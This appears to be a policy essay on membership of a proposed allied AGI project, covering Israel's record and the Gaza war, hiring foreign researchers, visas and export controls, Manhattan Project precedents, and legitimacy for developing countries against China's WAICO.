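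### Do twenty years of compliance outweigh the earlier sales?

The Israeli government is not publicly known to have sold China major weapons technology since 2005. This good record is more relevant than the Lavi allegations, which concern officials and rules from thirty years ago. The United States has also treated Israel as a partner by making it a founding signatory of Pax Silica, though the AI Diffusion Rule, which never took effect, would have capped Israel's chip purchases.

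But the record mainly shows that Israel obeys the United States when it would otherwise lose American weapons. The United States gives Israel about $3.8 billion in military aid a year. Netanyahu said in January 2026 that he wanted to phase out this aid within ten years. That would weaken American leverage, although Israel would still need spare parts for its F-35s. The other members of an AI project would have no comparable leverage over Israel. And if Israel voted as the United States wished, it would do little to restrain American power.

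American leverage has also failed when Israel thought its own security was at stake. In May 2024 President Biden withheld a shipment of 2,000-pound bombs to discourage an assault on Rafah, in southern Gaza, but Israel continued its operation there. This suggests Israel would keep the project's AI from China but might ignore limits on military use during a war.

Israel has also spied on the United States. Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, went to prison in the 1980s for passing secrets to Israel. An American intelligence estimate cited in the Snowden documents ranked Israel's services as the third most aggressive against the United States. The project would therefore have to guard against theft by Israel as well as leaks from it.

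### Gaza and the military use of AI

Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023 and took about 250 hostages. Israel's war in Gaza has killed more than 70,000 Palestinians, according to the territory's health ministry, whose count does not separate fighters from civilians.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told them that staff sometimes spent only 20 seconds checking a target, although the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army replied that it did not use AI to identify terrorists, that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. The army has not published records that would let outsiders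 determine which account is correct.

Suppliers can restrict such uses if they find out about them. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry after The Guardian and its Israeli partners reported that military intelligence was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. An AI project could cut off a customer in the same way, but cutting off Israel would be harder if it had a treaty right to the models.

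Israel's export policy has also caused harm. The defence ministry licensed foreign sales of Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and several governments used it against journalists and dissidents. The United States restricted NSO's access to American technology in 2021, and Israel then shortened the list of countries its companies could sell such tools to.

### The courts and the other members

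South Africa has accused Israel of genocide at the International Court of Justice. In January 2024 the court ordered Israel to prevent genocidal acts and let more aid into Gaza, but did not decide whether Israel had committed genocide. In November 2024 a separate body, the International Criminal Court, issued arrest warrants for Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant for alleged war crimes and crimes against humanity. Israel rejects the accusations and the criminal court's jurisdiction. It says it is defending itself against Hamas, that Hamas hides among civilians, and that Israel warns civilians before many attacks.

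All of Forethought's proposed founders except the United States belong to the International Criminal Court, whose members have a duty to arrest anyone under a court warrant. While a warrant is in force against an Israeli leader, most founders would have to either arrest that leader or breach their duty if they hosted them at a meeting.

The founders also disagree about Israel. In September 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 124 to 14 to demand that Israel end its occupation of Palestinian territory within a year. The United States voted against, Japan and New Zealand voted in favour, and the other six founders abstained.

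The size of that majority suggests that admitting Israel would make many developing countries less willing to accept the project's authority. Their reactions would differ, since India abstained and buys many Israeli weapons. Leaving Israel out would not remove the objection, because the United States, which would still lead the project, supplied many of the weapons used in Gaza.

Giving any country a vote in the project requires more trust than signing a contract with it, so Israel would face more scrutiny than an autocracy that sells the project electricity, even though Israel is a democracy with an independent press. Israeli citizens can vote out their government, but most Palestinians in the territories it occupies cannot. If the project denied votes to governments that used AI for repression or unlawful attacks, it would have to investigate the allegations about Gaza before admitting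 Israel, and apply the same standard to every other member.

Meanwhile, the project can employ Israeli engineers through American companies and leave cooperation on network defence to the two governments. Before sharing any technical secrets with Israeli companies, it could ask Israel to screen all Chinese investment in AI companies. The burden on Israel would be small, since Chinese investors made only five deals of any kind there in 2025.

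## Hiring foreign researchers without admitting their governments

If a country's main contribution would be its researchers, an allied project could hire them without admitting their government. The project could dismiss a researcher more easily than it could remove a member government, which may keep its vote for as long as the treaty lasts. American AI companies already recruit this way, and immigrants founded or co-founded 25 of the 42 American companies on Forbes' 2025 list of leading AI start-ups, according to the Institute for Progress' *Immigrant founders are making the United States the global leader in AI* (2025).

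### Where AI researchers come from and where they work

The best-known figures come from MacroPolo, a research group at the Paulson Institute, which sampled authors at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. For 2019, it picked 175 of the 1,428 accepted papers at random and traced their 675 authors. It used the country of each author's first degree as a rough substitute for country of origin. MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) repeated the study for 2022.

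| | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| **All authors** | | |
| First degree from China | 29% | 47% |
| Working at US institutions | 59% | 42% |
| Working at Chinese institutions | 11% | 28% |
| **Authors at US institutions** | | |
| First degree from the US | 31% | 37% |
| First degree from China | 27% | 38% |
| First degree from elsewhere | 42% | 25% |

The 38 per cent figure for Chinese researchers comes from KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. MacroPolo gives 75 per cent for Americans and Chinese together, which leaves 37 per cent for Americans.

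The largest group of foreigners in American AI research comes from the country least likely to join the project. If the project hired only citizens of its member countries, it would lose more than a third of the American AI research workforce. All other foreign countries together supplied only a quarter of that workforce in 2022.

These figures are old, and conference papers are a poor guide to companies that publish little of their best work. *From Beijing to San Francisco* (Praas, Spanz et al., 2025) examined every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found research concentrating in Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco, but it classified authors by employer rather than country of origin.

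Most of the Chinese researchers who were already in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked the 100 people in the 2019 sample who had Chinese first degrees and studied or worked at American institutions. By 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 had moved to Chinese ones and three had gone elsewhere. With a sample this small, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 79 to 92 per cent. The study classifies institutions by their headquarters, so somebody who moved to an American company's laboratory in Beijing would apparently count as having stayed.

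Yang Zhilin, one of the ten who left for China, founded the AI company Moonshot. So even a project that kept nearly nine in ten of its foreign researchers could train the founder of a rival.

A study of DeepSeek by Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart for the Hoover Institution (2026) looks more worrying. They traced 356 people credited on the company's seven main papers and found career records for 271, of whom 145 had only ever worked or studied at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had once been affiliated with an American institution, and most of those were now in China. The sample can't be used to estimate how many Chinese researchers leave America, because people who write DeepSeek's papers tend to live in China, but it does show that China can build strong models largely with people who never worked or studied in America.

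The United States now gains fewer AI researchers through migration than it did in 2022. Stanford HAI measures arrivals minus departures among AI authors and inventors, using data that leave out talent in China. America's net gain fell from 324.6 in 2022 to 26.0 in 2025. If these are monthly averages, the country gained about 310 people in 2025, when it already had 220,520. The summary on Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) page describes this as a fall in the number of people moving to America, but more departures would also reduce the net gain.

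### What the atomic bomb project learned

The American atomic bomb project hired foreigners individually and also admitted a foreign state. Enrico Fermi left Fascist Italy in 1938 and was legally an enemy alien for most of 1942. That December, he led the team that produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction. Hans Bethe, a refugee from Germany, headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb.

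Security officers distrusted some of these refugees. In 1940 Army intelligence advised against giving secret work to Fermi or to Leo Szilard, a Hungarian. Two years later Leslie Groves, the general in charge of the project, tried to have Szilard interned, but the secretary of war refused. Army agents followed Szilard during the war and found no evidence of spying.

The refugees' example makes hiring foreigners look safer than it is, because most of them hated the governments they had fled. A British or Indian researcher hired today might be on good terms with their own government and see little harm in passing it information.

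Excluding France from the atomic bomb project did not keep the secret from Charles de Gaulle, because French scientists worked at an Anglo-Canadian nuclear laboratory in Montreal. When he visited Ottawa in July 1944, three of them arranged to tell him about the bomb. That November their colleague Hans Halban went to newly liberated Paris and discussed the work with his former chief, Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who was a communist. Britain had approved the trip, which infuriated Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project. The scientists came from an allied country and thought its leaders had a right to know.

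Britain wanted a formal role in the Manhattan Project. It had been ahead of the United States in atomic research in 1941, but in January 1943 the Americans sharply reduced the information they shared with it. The Quebec Agreement restored part of the exchange that August. It set up a committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian, and barred Britain and the United States from sharing information with other countries without each other's consent. About two dozen scientists from a British mission then worked at Los Alamos.

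One of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist who had fled to Britain in 1933 and had been spying for the Soviet Union since 1941. MI5, the British security service, had reports of his communism but judged the risk acceptable. Groves accepted Britain's assurance that it had vetted the mission's members, and he did not investigate them himself. In June 1945 Fuchs gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb.

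Groves might not have caught Fuchs either, but he could hardly have checked the British scientists again without insulting an ally. An AI project that admitted other governments should set a rule at the start that its own investigators vet everyone who handles secrets, whichever country sends them.

British membership ended soon after the war. The McMahon Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing nuclear weapons information with any other country. Most members of Congress did not know about the Quebec Agreement when they passed the act. But the British scientists had taken home much of what they had learned. William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the development of the bomb that Britain tested in 1952. Full cooperation resumed only in 1958.

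### Visas

An American laboratory would probably bring in many foreign researchers on the H-1B, a visa for graduates in specialised jobs. It lasts three years and can be extended for three more, according to JURIST's *US appeals court continues ban on $100K fee for H-1B visas* (2026). Congress caps new H-1Bs at 65,000 a year, plus 20,000 for people with advanced American degrees. Universities, non-profit research organisations and government laboratories are exempt from the cap, so a government-run project might not have to compete for places.

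In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B applications for workers abroad. A court in Washington upheld the fee that December, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). A Massachusetts judge struck it down nationwide in June 2026, ruling that it was a tax the president had no authority to impose, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *First Circuit Denies Government's Request to Stay Decision*. An appeals court left that ruling in force in July. Trump nevertheless extended the fee order to September 2027, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump extends H-1B fee amid push to restrict foreign hiring* (2026).

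An AGI project could easily afford the fee. For 1,000 researchers it would come to $100 million, or 0.01 per cent of the cost of a $1 trillion training run. The changing rules are a bigger problem, because good researchers have other offers and may not want to move their families to a country whose visa policy they can't predict.

The most accomplished researchers can often use the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap. Permanent residence would be better, because American export rules don't treat permanent residents as foreigners. But people born in any one country can normally get only about 7 per cent of employment-based green cards each year, so Indian and Chinese applicants often wait many years. Congress could make an exception for the project. A 1949 law already allows the government to admit up to 100 people a year, including family members, as permanent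 residents for national security or intelligence reasons.

### Security clearances and "deemed exports"

If the government classified the project's research, foreign researchers would need permission to see it as well as a visa. Normally only American citizens can get a security clearance. But under a 1995 executive order, an agency with a compelling reason can give a foreign expert limited access for a particular project if investigators can check the last ten years of the expert's life. Even then, the expert may see only what the United States would be willing to release to the expert's own country.

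That condition makes it much harder to hire people without regard to their governments. A British researcher's access would depend on how much the US government trusted Britain, and a Chinese researcher would see almost nothing. Citizenship would solve the problem, but it usually takes five years of permanent residence, and the project might already have built AGI by then.

Export controls also tie researchers' access to their countries, even when nothing is classified. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. If a company needs a licence to send a design to China, it also needs one to show the design to a Chinese citizen in its California office. A Chinese-born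 researcher who later became Canadian would count as Canadian.

The rule most clearly covers researchers who work directly with model weights, because the weights are the technology itself. It is much less clear that it covers an employee who only asks the model questions. The Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release unless it reveals the technology.

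The order of June 2026 did not make this distinction. It barred Anthropic's own foreign employees from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5 without a licence, presumably including people who had helped build them. According to Mayer Brown, the exemptions of 26 June let these employees use Mythos 5 again but did not mention Fable 5.

The law firm mentions no excluded nationalities, so the exemption apparently covered even Chinese citizens. An allied project would need a law giving its staff the same protection from the start, because it could not work steadily if a letter could bar half its researchers from their own model.

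### Does nationality predict theft?

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and software engineer at Google, committed the most important proven theft from an American AI company. From May 2022 he copied more than 1,000 confidential files about Google's AI chips and data centres to a personal account. Pasting the material into a notes program on a work laptop and converting it to PDF files helped him avoid detection. Meanwhile he became chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and founded another. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

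Ding's behaviour was a better warning sign than his nationality. He uploaded files for about a year, had undisclosed jobs, and got a colleague to scan his badge at a Google building while he was in China. Checks on any of these could have exposed him sooner, and would work equally well on Americans. Anthony Levandowski, an American engineer, also stole from Google, and pleaded guilty in 2020 to taking a trade secret from its self-driving car project before he joined Uber.

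Place of birth does have some value in predicting espionage. Alex Nowrasteh of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration, counted 1,485 people identified as spying on the US government or American companies between 1990 and 2019. About 60 per cent were born abroad. In an average year, one in 2.2 million foreign-born residents was identified as a spy, compared with one in 13 million native-born Americans, a sixfold difference.

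The real difference may be smaller, because the count includes only identified spies, and the authorities may look harder at foreigners. Sheehan and Zhuang note that many prominent cases against Chinese researchers collapsed. The rates also describe the general population, not researchers who have passed a background check. A project could reasonably investigate citizens of hostile countries more thoroughly, but the figures don't justify rejecting all of them.

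A ban on foreign-born staff would not have protected the atomic bomb's secrets either. Of the four known Soviet spies at Los Alamos, only Fuchs was born abroad. Theodore Hall, David Greenglass and Oscar Seborer were all born in New York. The ban would have kept out Fuchs but not the other three, and it would also have kept out Fermi and Bethe.

### What hiring cannot replace

A researcher's home government may interfere. Forethought says that excluded countries could threaten, among other things, to ban their citizens from working for the project. A 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support state intelligence work, and the Chinese government can put pressure on researchers' relatives who still live in China. News reports in 2025 said that Chinese authorities had advised leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

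Friendly governments can call people home too. Israel called up about 300,000 reservists in October 2023, many of them technology workers. A government could promise not to obstruct the project's recruitment when it joins the coalition, but it could make the same promise in a bilateral agreement without getting a vote.

Hiring can also harm the countries that researchers leave. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) argues that emigration to the big technology hubs further weakens poorer countries' ability to develop AI. Recent losses have been small. If Stanford HAI's figures are again read as monthly averages, Canada lost about 85 AI authors and inventors in 2025 and India about 200, less than half a per cent of each country's total. But a well-funded project would try to recruit the best researchers, and an ally that lost its leading laboratory's senior staff might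 resent it.

Hiring foreign researchers would give the project their knowledge, but not chips or the machines used to make them. An engineer from ASML knows a lot about lithography machines, but the project would still have to buy the machines from ASML.

Foreign researchers also don't give the project their country's consent, and they have little power to restrain the government that employs them. In July 1945 Szilard and about 70 other scientists signed a petition urging President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had first been offered public terms and refused them. The petition probably never reached him. Britain, by contrast, had a formal right under the Quebec Agreement to refuse the bomb's use, although its representatives agreed to it that month without serious argument.

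### When AI does more of the research

AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, which reduces the value of a large national workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that research output depends equally on people and computing power, so that it rises with the square root of the number of researchers. Stanford HAI counts 50,460 AI authors and inventors in India, or 23 per cent of the American total. Adding all of them to the American workforce would raise output by about 11 per cent. If AI did enough of the work to reduce people's weight in the formula from a half to a tenth, the same addition would raise output by only 2 per cent.

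The formula assumes that computing power can easily replace people. If AI ran every experiment but people still had to choose which ones were worth running, a few excellent researchers could become more valuable than ever. But the project could hire them individually, so even then its researchers would give a country only a weak claim to membership.

A smaller staff would also be easier to protect. If each person with access to secrets had an independent one in 1,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, a project with 3,000 such people would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one leak. With 300 people, the chance would be 26 per cent.

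But stealing the model would then do more damage, because a thief with enough chips could run thousands of copies of an AI that does research. Computing power would limit how much research either the project or the thief could do. This strengthens the case for admitting countries that supply chips and memory, and weakens it for those that mainly offer engineers.

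## What including developing countries would add to legitimacy

Most developing countries make neither AI chips nor memory, and the project could hire their researchers without admitting their governments. The best argument for giving some of them seats is that it would make the project more legitimate, but "legitimate" has more than one meaning.

### The right to rule and the belief in it

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane distinguish two meanings of legitimacy. An institution is legitimate in the moral sense if it has the right to rule, which includes making rules and penalizing violations. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people widely believe it has this right. A project could treat Indonesians fairly and still be unpopular with them, or win their support with cheap AI models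 while ignoring their interests.

Buchanan and Keohane do not think that the consent of governments is enough to create a right to rule, because many governments do not represent their people and weak states may have little choice. They look for the continuing consent of democratic states, along with several other conditions. A few new members would help with some of these more than with others:

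| Condition | What two or three developing democracies would add |
|---|---|
| Democratic states keep consenting | Their own consent, but nobody else's |
| The institution does not persist in serious human rights abuses | Some protection, if they can block a decision |
| It brings benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly beat | Very little |
| It follows its own rules and stated goals | More insiders who can object |
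| Outsiders can get enough information to challenge it | Little, as long as the work is secret |

Including developing countries would mainly make the project's decision-making procedure fairer. Good results depend much more on whether the AI is safe and who gets the profits, and the project could share profits with countries that have no vote.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019) ran a survey experiment in four countries in different parts of the world. People had more confidence in an international organisation when they were told good things about how it made decisions or what it achieved. A wider range of qualities affected confidence in economic bodies than in security or climate bodies. An AGI project would be both an economic and a security body, so the result is hard to apply to it.

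Dellmuth and Tallberg (2021) tested almost 10,000 people in three countries to see whose statements changed their minds. Statements by governments and civil society groups had more effect than those by the international organisations themselves, and criticism had more effect than praise. An excluded government that attacked the project could therefore do more damage than the project's own publicity could repair. A government with a seat would have less reason to attack it, though its praise might not persuade many people. Neither experiment was about AI.

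### Who has had a say so far

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), an advisory body to the United Nations examined seven major international AI initiatives outside the UN. It found that 118 countries, mostly developing ones, took part in none of them, while seven countries took part in all.

The second number means little, because one of the initiatives was a G7 statement that only seven countries could make. The figure of 118 is more informative, but it overstates how many people are unrepresented. China, India, Indonesia, Brazil and Nigeria signed the declaration of the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in England, which was one of the seven initiatives. The count also leaves out UN agreements on AI, in which nearly every country has a voice.

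Countries that help negotiate an agreement do not always join it. Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the Council of Europe's AI convention, a binding treaty on AI and human rights, but *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* reports that no developing country had signed it by July 2025. The paper recommends that developing countries help start such agreements, rather than being invited to the sidelines of meetings or asked to sign what others have already drafted.

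Forethought would invite other countries only after a small group of democracies had struck a deal with the United States, which is the approach the study objects to.

### The argument for seats

The argument for admitting some developing countries has four steps:

1. AGI will affect everyone.
2. People whom it affects should have a say in how it is built and used.
3. Governments can speak for their people.
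4. Seats for some developing countries would therefore make the project more legitimate.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, because AGI would change wages and trade everywhere, including in countries that never bought it.

The second premise is too broad. American interest rates affect Indonesian borrowers, yet few people think Indonesia should vote on them. It is easier to defend the narrower premise that people should have a say in rules that an institution enforces on them. Forethought's project would enforce rules on outsiders, since it would exclude countries from AI trade if they trained very large models without permission. It would therefore owe outsiders more of a say than a company that only sold them AI would.

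The third premise is often false. A government that jails its opponents can promise to obey a training limit, but its vote is weak evidence of what its citizens want. Even an elected government represents only its own country. The nine founding countries in Forethought's proposal have about 9 per cent of the world's people. Adding Brazil, Indonesia and Nigeria would raise that to about 18 per cent, but would still leave countries such as Bangladesh and Ethiopia unrepresented.

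How the project chose these members would also matter. If Washington picked three friendly governments, other developing countries would have good reason to see them as Washington's representatives rather than their own. The Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in poorer countries, has a fairer method. Developing countries hold half of the 24 seats on its board, and regional groups choose who fills most of those seats. African governments have shown that they can agree on AI. In April 2025, 49 of the African Union's 55 members endorsed a joint declaration. An elected African seat would represent far more people than a seat for Nigeria alone, though an AGI project might reasonably require the country filling it to be a democracy.

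The fourth premise holds only if a seat brings influence. In November 2024 the International Monetary Fund gave sub-Saharan Africa a third seat on its board. The region gained another representative in discussions, but its voting power did not change, because votes depend mainly on each country's financial quota.

The Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental group founded in 2020, is a similar warning. It grew from 14 countries and the European Union to 29 members, including India, Brazil and Senegal. Natorski (2025) writes in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that France and Canada, its main sponsors, still dominated its structure, and that its budget was uncertain and its mandate unclear.

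In MacAskill's plan, newcomers would have real influence only if the project counted them as founders. Adding three founders would bring the total to twelve, and any five could block a major decision. Three developing countries would then need only two allies, perhaps Canada and New Zealand, to stop the project from training the AI to favour American interests. This power to block decisions would also create a real risk of delay.

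### Shares and promises for countries outside

Forethought admits that its proposed founding members are unrepresentative, and offers outsiders other benefits. One is the reserved 10 per cent of the equity, half of it split equally among countries in good standing and half by population. If both were in good standing, Dominica, a Caribbean country of about 66,000 people, would receive as much from the equal half as Indonesia, which has about 286 million, but far less from the half split by population.

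Suppose that all 193 UN members qualify and that the world has 8.3 billion people. The equal part gives every country 5 ÷ 193, or 0.026 per cent of the equity. Indonesia has 3.4 per cent of the world's people, so it also gets 3.4 per cent of the other 5 per cent, or 0.172 per cent of the total. If the project paid out $1 trillion of profit in a year, the two countries would receive:

| | Dominica | Indonesia |
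|---|---|---|
| Equal part | 0.026% | 0.026% |
| Population part | 0.00004% | 0.172% |
| Total equity | 0.026% | 0.198% |
| Payment | $260 million | $2.0 billion |
| Payment per person | About $3,900 | About $7 |

Dominica would do very well, but most people in developing countries live in large states that would get a few dollars per person. Splitting the whole 10 per cent by population would give every person in the world about $12. On profits of $1 trillion, the 10 per cent would come to $100 billion, about half of what rich countries spent on development aid in 2024. That would be poor compensation if AGI took away much of people's paid work, though profits might then be far larger.

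The money would also go to governments, which might not pass it on.

Besides model access and trade, the benefits would be members' promises not to use AI to persecute people on their soil, to respect other countries' sovereignty, and to give outsiders "a fair share of newly-valuable resources". The draft does not explain what would count as fair.

These promises would be hard to enforce against the United States. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, so the United States could veto the penalty if it used the project's AI to break into Indonesia's government networks. An outside court or arbitration panel could correct this without giving Indonesia a seat, as long as the members agreed in advance to obey its rulings.

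Developing countries have recent reasons to doubt such promises. COVAX, a programme to share COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to supply two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about half, partly because rich countries had bought much of the early supply. The American order of June 2026 cut off even close allies from Anthropic's best models. A government with no seat in the coalition would reasonably expect to be served last in a shortage.

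### China's competing offer

China is trying to attract the same countries with its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It proposed WAICO in July 2025 but failed to get formal approval that year. According to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, 29 countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters.

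The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. Eight more countries (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica) signed on 30 and 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026).

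The organisation is attractive because it requires so little of its members. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared WAICO's proposed design with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. Western-led bodies such as the Global Partnership on AI admit countries that share certain values, and concentrate on rights and safety. WAICO would admit any sovereign state, whatever its form of government, and concentrate on helping poorer countries get and use AI. This would broaden its membership, but the members may agree on very little.

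Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, scored how much weight each document gave to different principles. They added the scores for sovereignty, development and openness, then subtracted those for rights and safety. WAICO scored +2.0, the Global Partnership −1.0 and the EU's AI Act −2.0.

The formula favours positive scores because it adds three principles and subtracts only two, so a document that gave full weight to all five would score +1.0. WAICO was also scored only on statements of intent, while the AI Act is a finished law. The finding that rich countries' institutions neglect development is better supported, since none of the eight Western and like-minded bodies got the top score for it.

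Their paper, drafted in June, made three predictions that the July signing partly tests. They expected mostly developing countries to join WAICO, and that has happened. They expected no test of political values for membership, and Xinhua's account of the agreement mentions the purposes of the UN Charter but no such test. They also expected few members to belong to the Global Partnership too. Brazil and Serbia belong to both, but the reports name no rich Western democracy among the signatories.

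At the Shanghai conference that followed the signing, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that a handful of countries or companies could not govern AI and that "every nation needs a seat at the table", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Critics could easily cite that statement against a project with nine founders.

Membership of WAICO may not be worth much, however. Guey and colleagues gave it one point out of five for its institutional machinery, and it had no known budget or voting rules at the time. By 10 November it had 38 founding members, but China was the first to approve the agreement, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). Nothing reported about WAICO suggests that its members have any control over Chinese AI companies. But China has promised to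 fund 5,000 research projects in developing countries over five years, along with training programmes. Its open-weight models are also cheap to use, although Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to some of its leading ones.

### Countries that joined both sides

Kazakhstan signed Pax Silica on 25 June 2026 and WAICO three weeks later. *Kazakhstan Navigates Rival U.S. and China AI Frameworks* (Haidar, 2026) described it as the only country known to have joined both, and Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO* reported the same in September. Some accounts say Singapore has also joined both. It could have joined WAICO after July, since WAICO had 38 founding members in November, one more than the 37 signatures announced by the end of July.

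Looser groups share more members. Natorski lists Laos and Vietnam among the 54 countries in a "friends group" that supports the G7's principles for AI, and both have also signed the WAICO agreement. Many governments evidently see no contradiction in joining any group that might bring them technology or investment.

The United States wants to make these countries choose between its AI initiative and rival ones. Reuters' *US to Tell Partners They Must Pick Sides in AI Race* (2026) reported in August that it planned to warn its partners against joining rival groups. Haidar describes a draft letter warning the 35 governments that had signed the American statement on AI in June that membership of a competing initiative could endanger their place in the American one. Zamir Karazhanov, a Kazakh political scientist, told Haidar that his country was unlikely to give up working with China on AI.

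An allied project would have to keep its research from WAICO members but could still let them vote on how to share profits, because Beijing would learn nothing dangerous from that debate. Refusing a vote to every WAICO member would exclude Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa, three of the largest democracies in the developing world.

### What seats would buy and cost

The project most needs developing countries to help enforce the ban on outside training. At present they have little to enforce, since few of them have a data centre large enough to exceed MacAskill's limit. If the project lowered the limit to 10²⁵ operations, a developer could reach it with 3,200 chips, which would draw only about 5 megawatts and could be put in almost any country. The project would then need inspectors in countries whose governments it had ignored.

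Votes might not be necessary to get that help. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has more than 180 members without nuclear weapons, which accepted inspections without gaining any say over the nuclear powers' arsenals. In return they got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament. Many of them now complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. The treaty's history suggests that benefits can secure compliance for decades, but also that broken promises weaken belief in an institution's right to rule.

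Adding members would make a leak more likely. Under the earlier illustrative figures, a coalition of nine has a 16.6 per cent chance of a serious leak each year. Adding three members that each had a vote, little technical information and a 1 per cent yearly chance of leaking would raise this to 19.1 per cent. If a leak cost $1 trillion, the expected loss would rise by about $25 billion a year. The project could avoid most of this increase by letting the new members vote only on matters it could safely publish, such as the values it trains the AI to follow and the division of profits.

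How much newcomers would slow decisions depends on how often they would disagree. If each of the nine founders independently had an 80 per cent chance of supporting a proposal, at least six would support it 91 per cent of the time. If three newcomers joined as founders and were just as likely to agree, at least eight of the twelve would support it 93 per cent of the time. If each newcomer had only a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, that would fall to 80 per cent. The drop would be tolerable for a decision about profits, but dangerous if the members had to stop a training run that night. The newcomers should therefore have no vote on emergencies.

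Two or three elected seats with these limits would be worth having, mainly because the members who held them could block an AI trained to serve only the founders. The seats would not make the project representative of humanity, and most people in poorer countries would gain more from larger payments and from promises that an outside court could enforce. Inviting a few of these countries' governments to help draft the treaty would carry even less risk, since the project would not yet have a model to steal.
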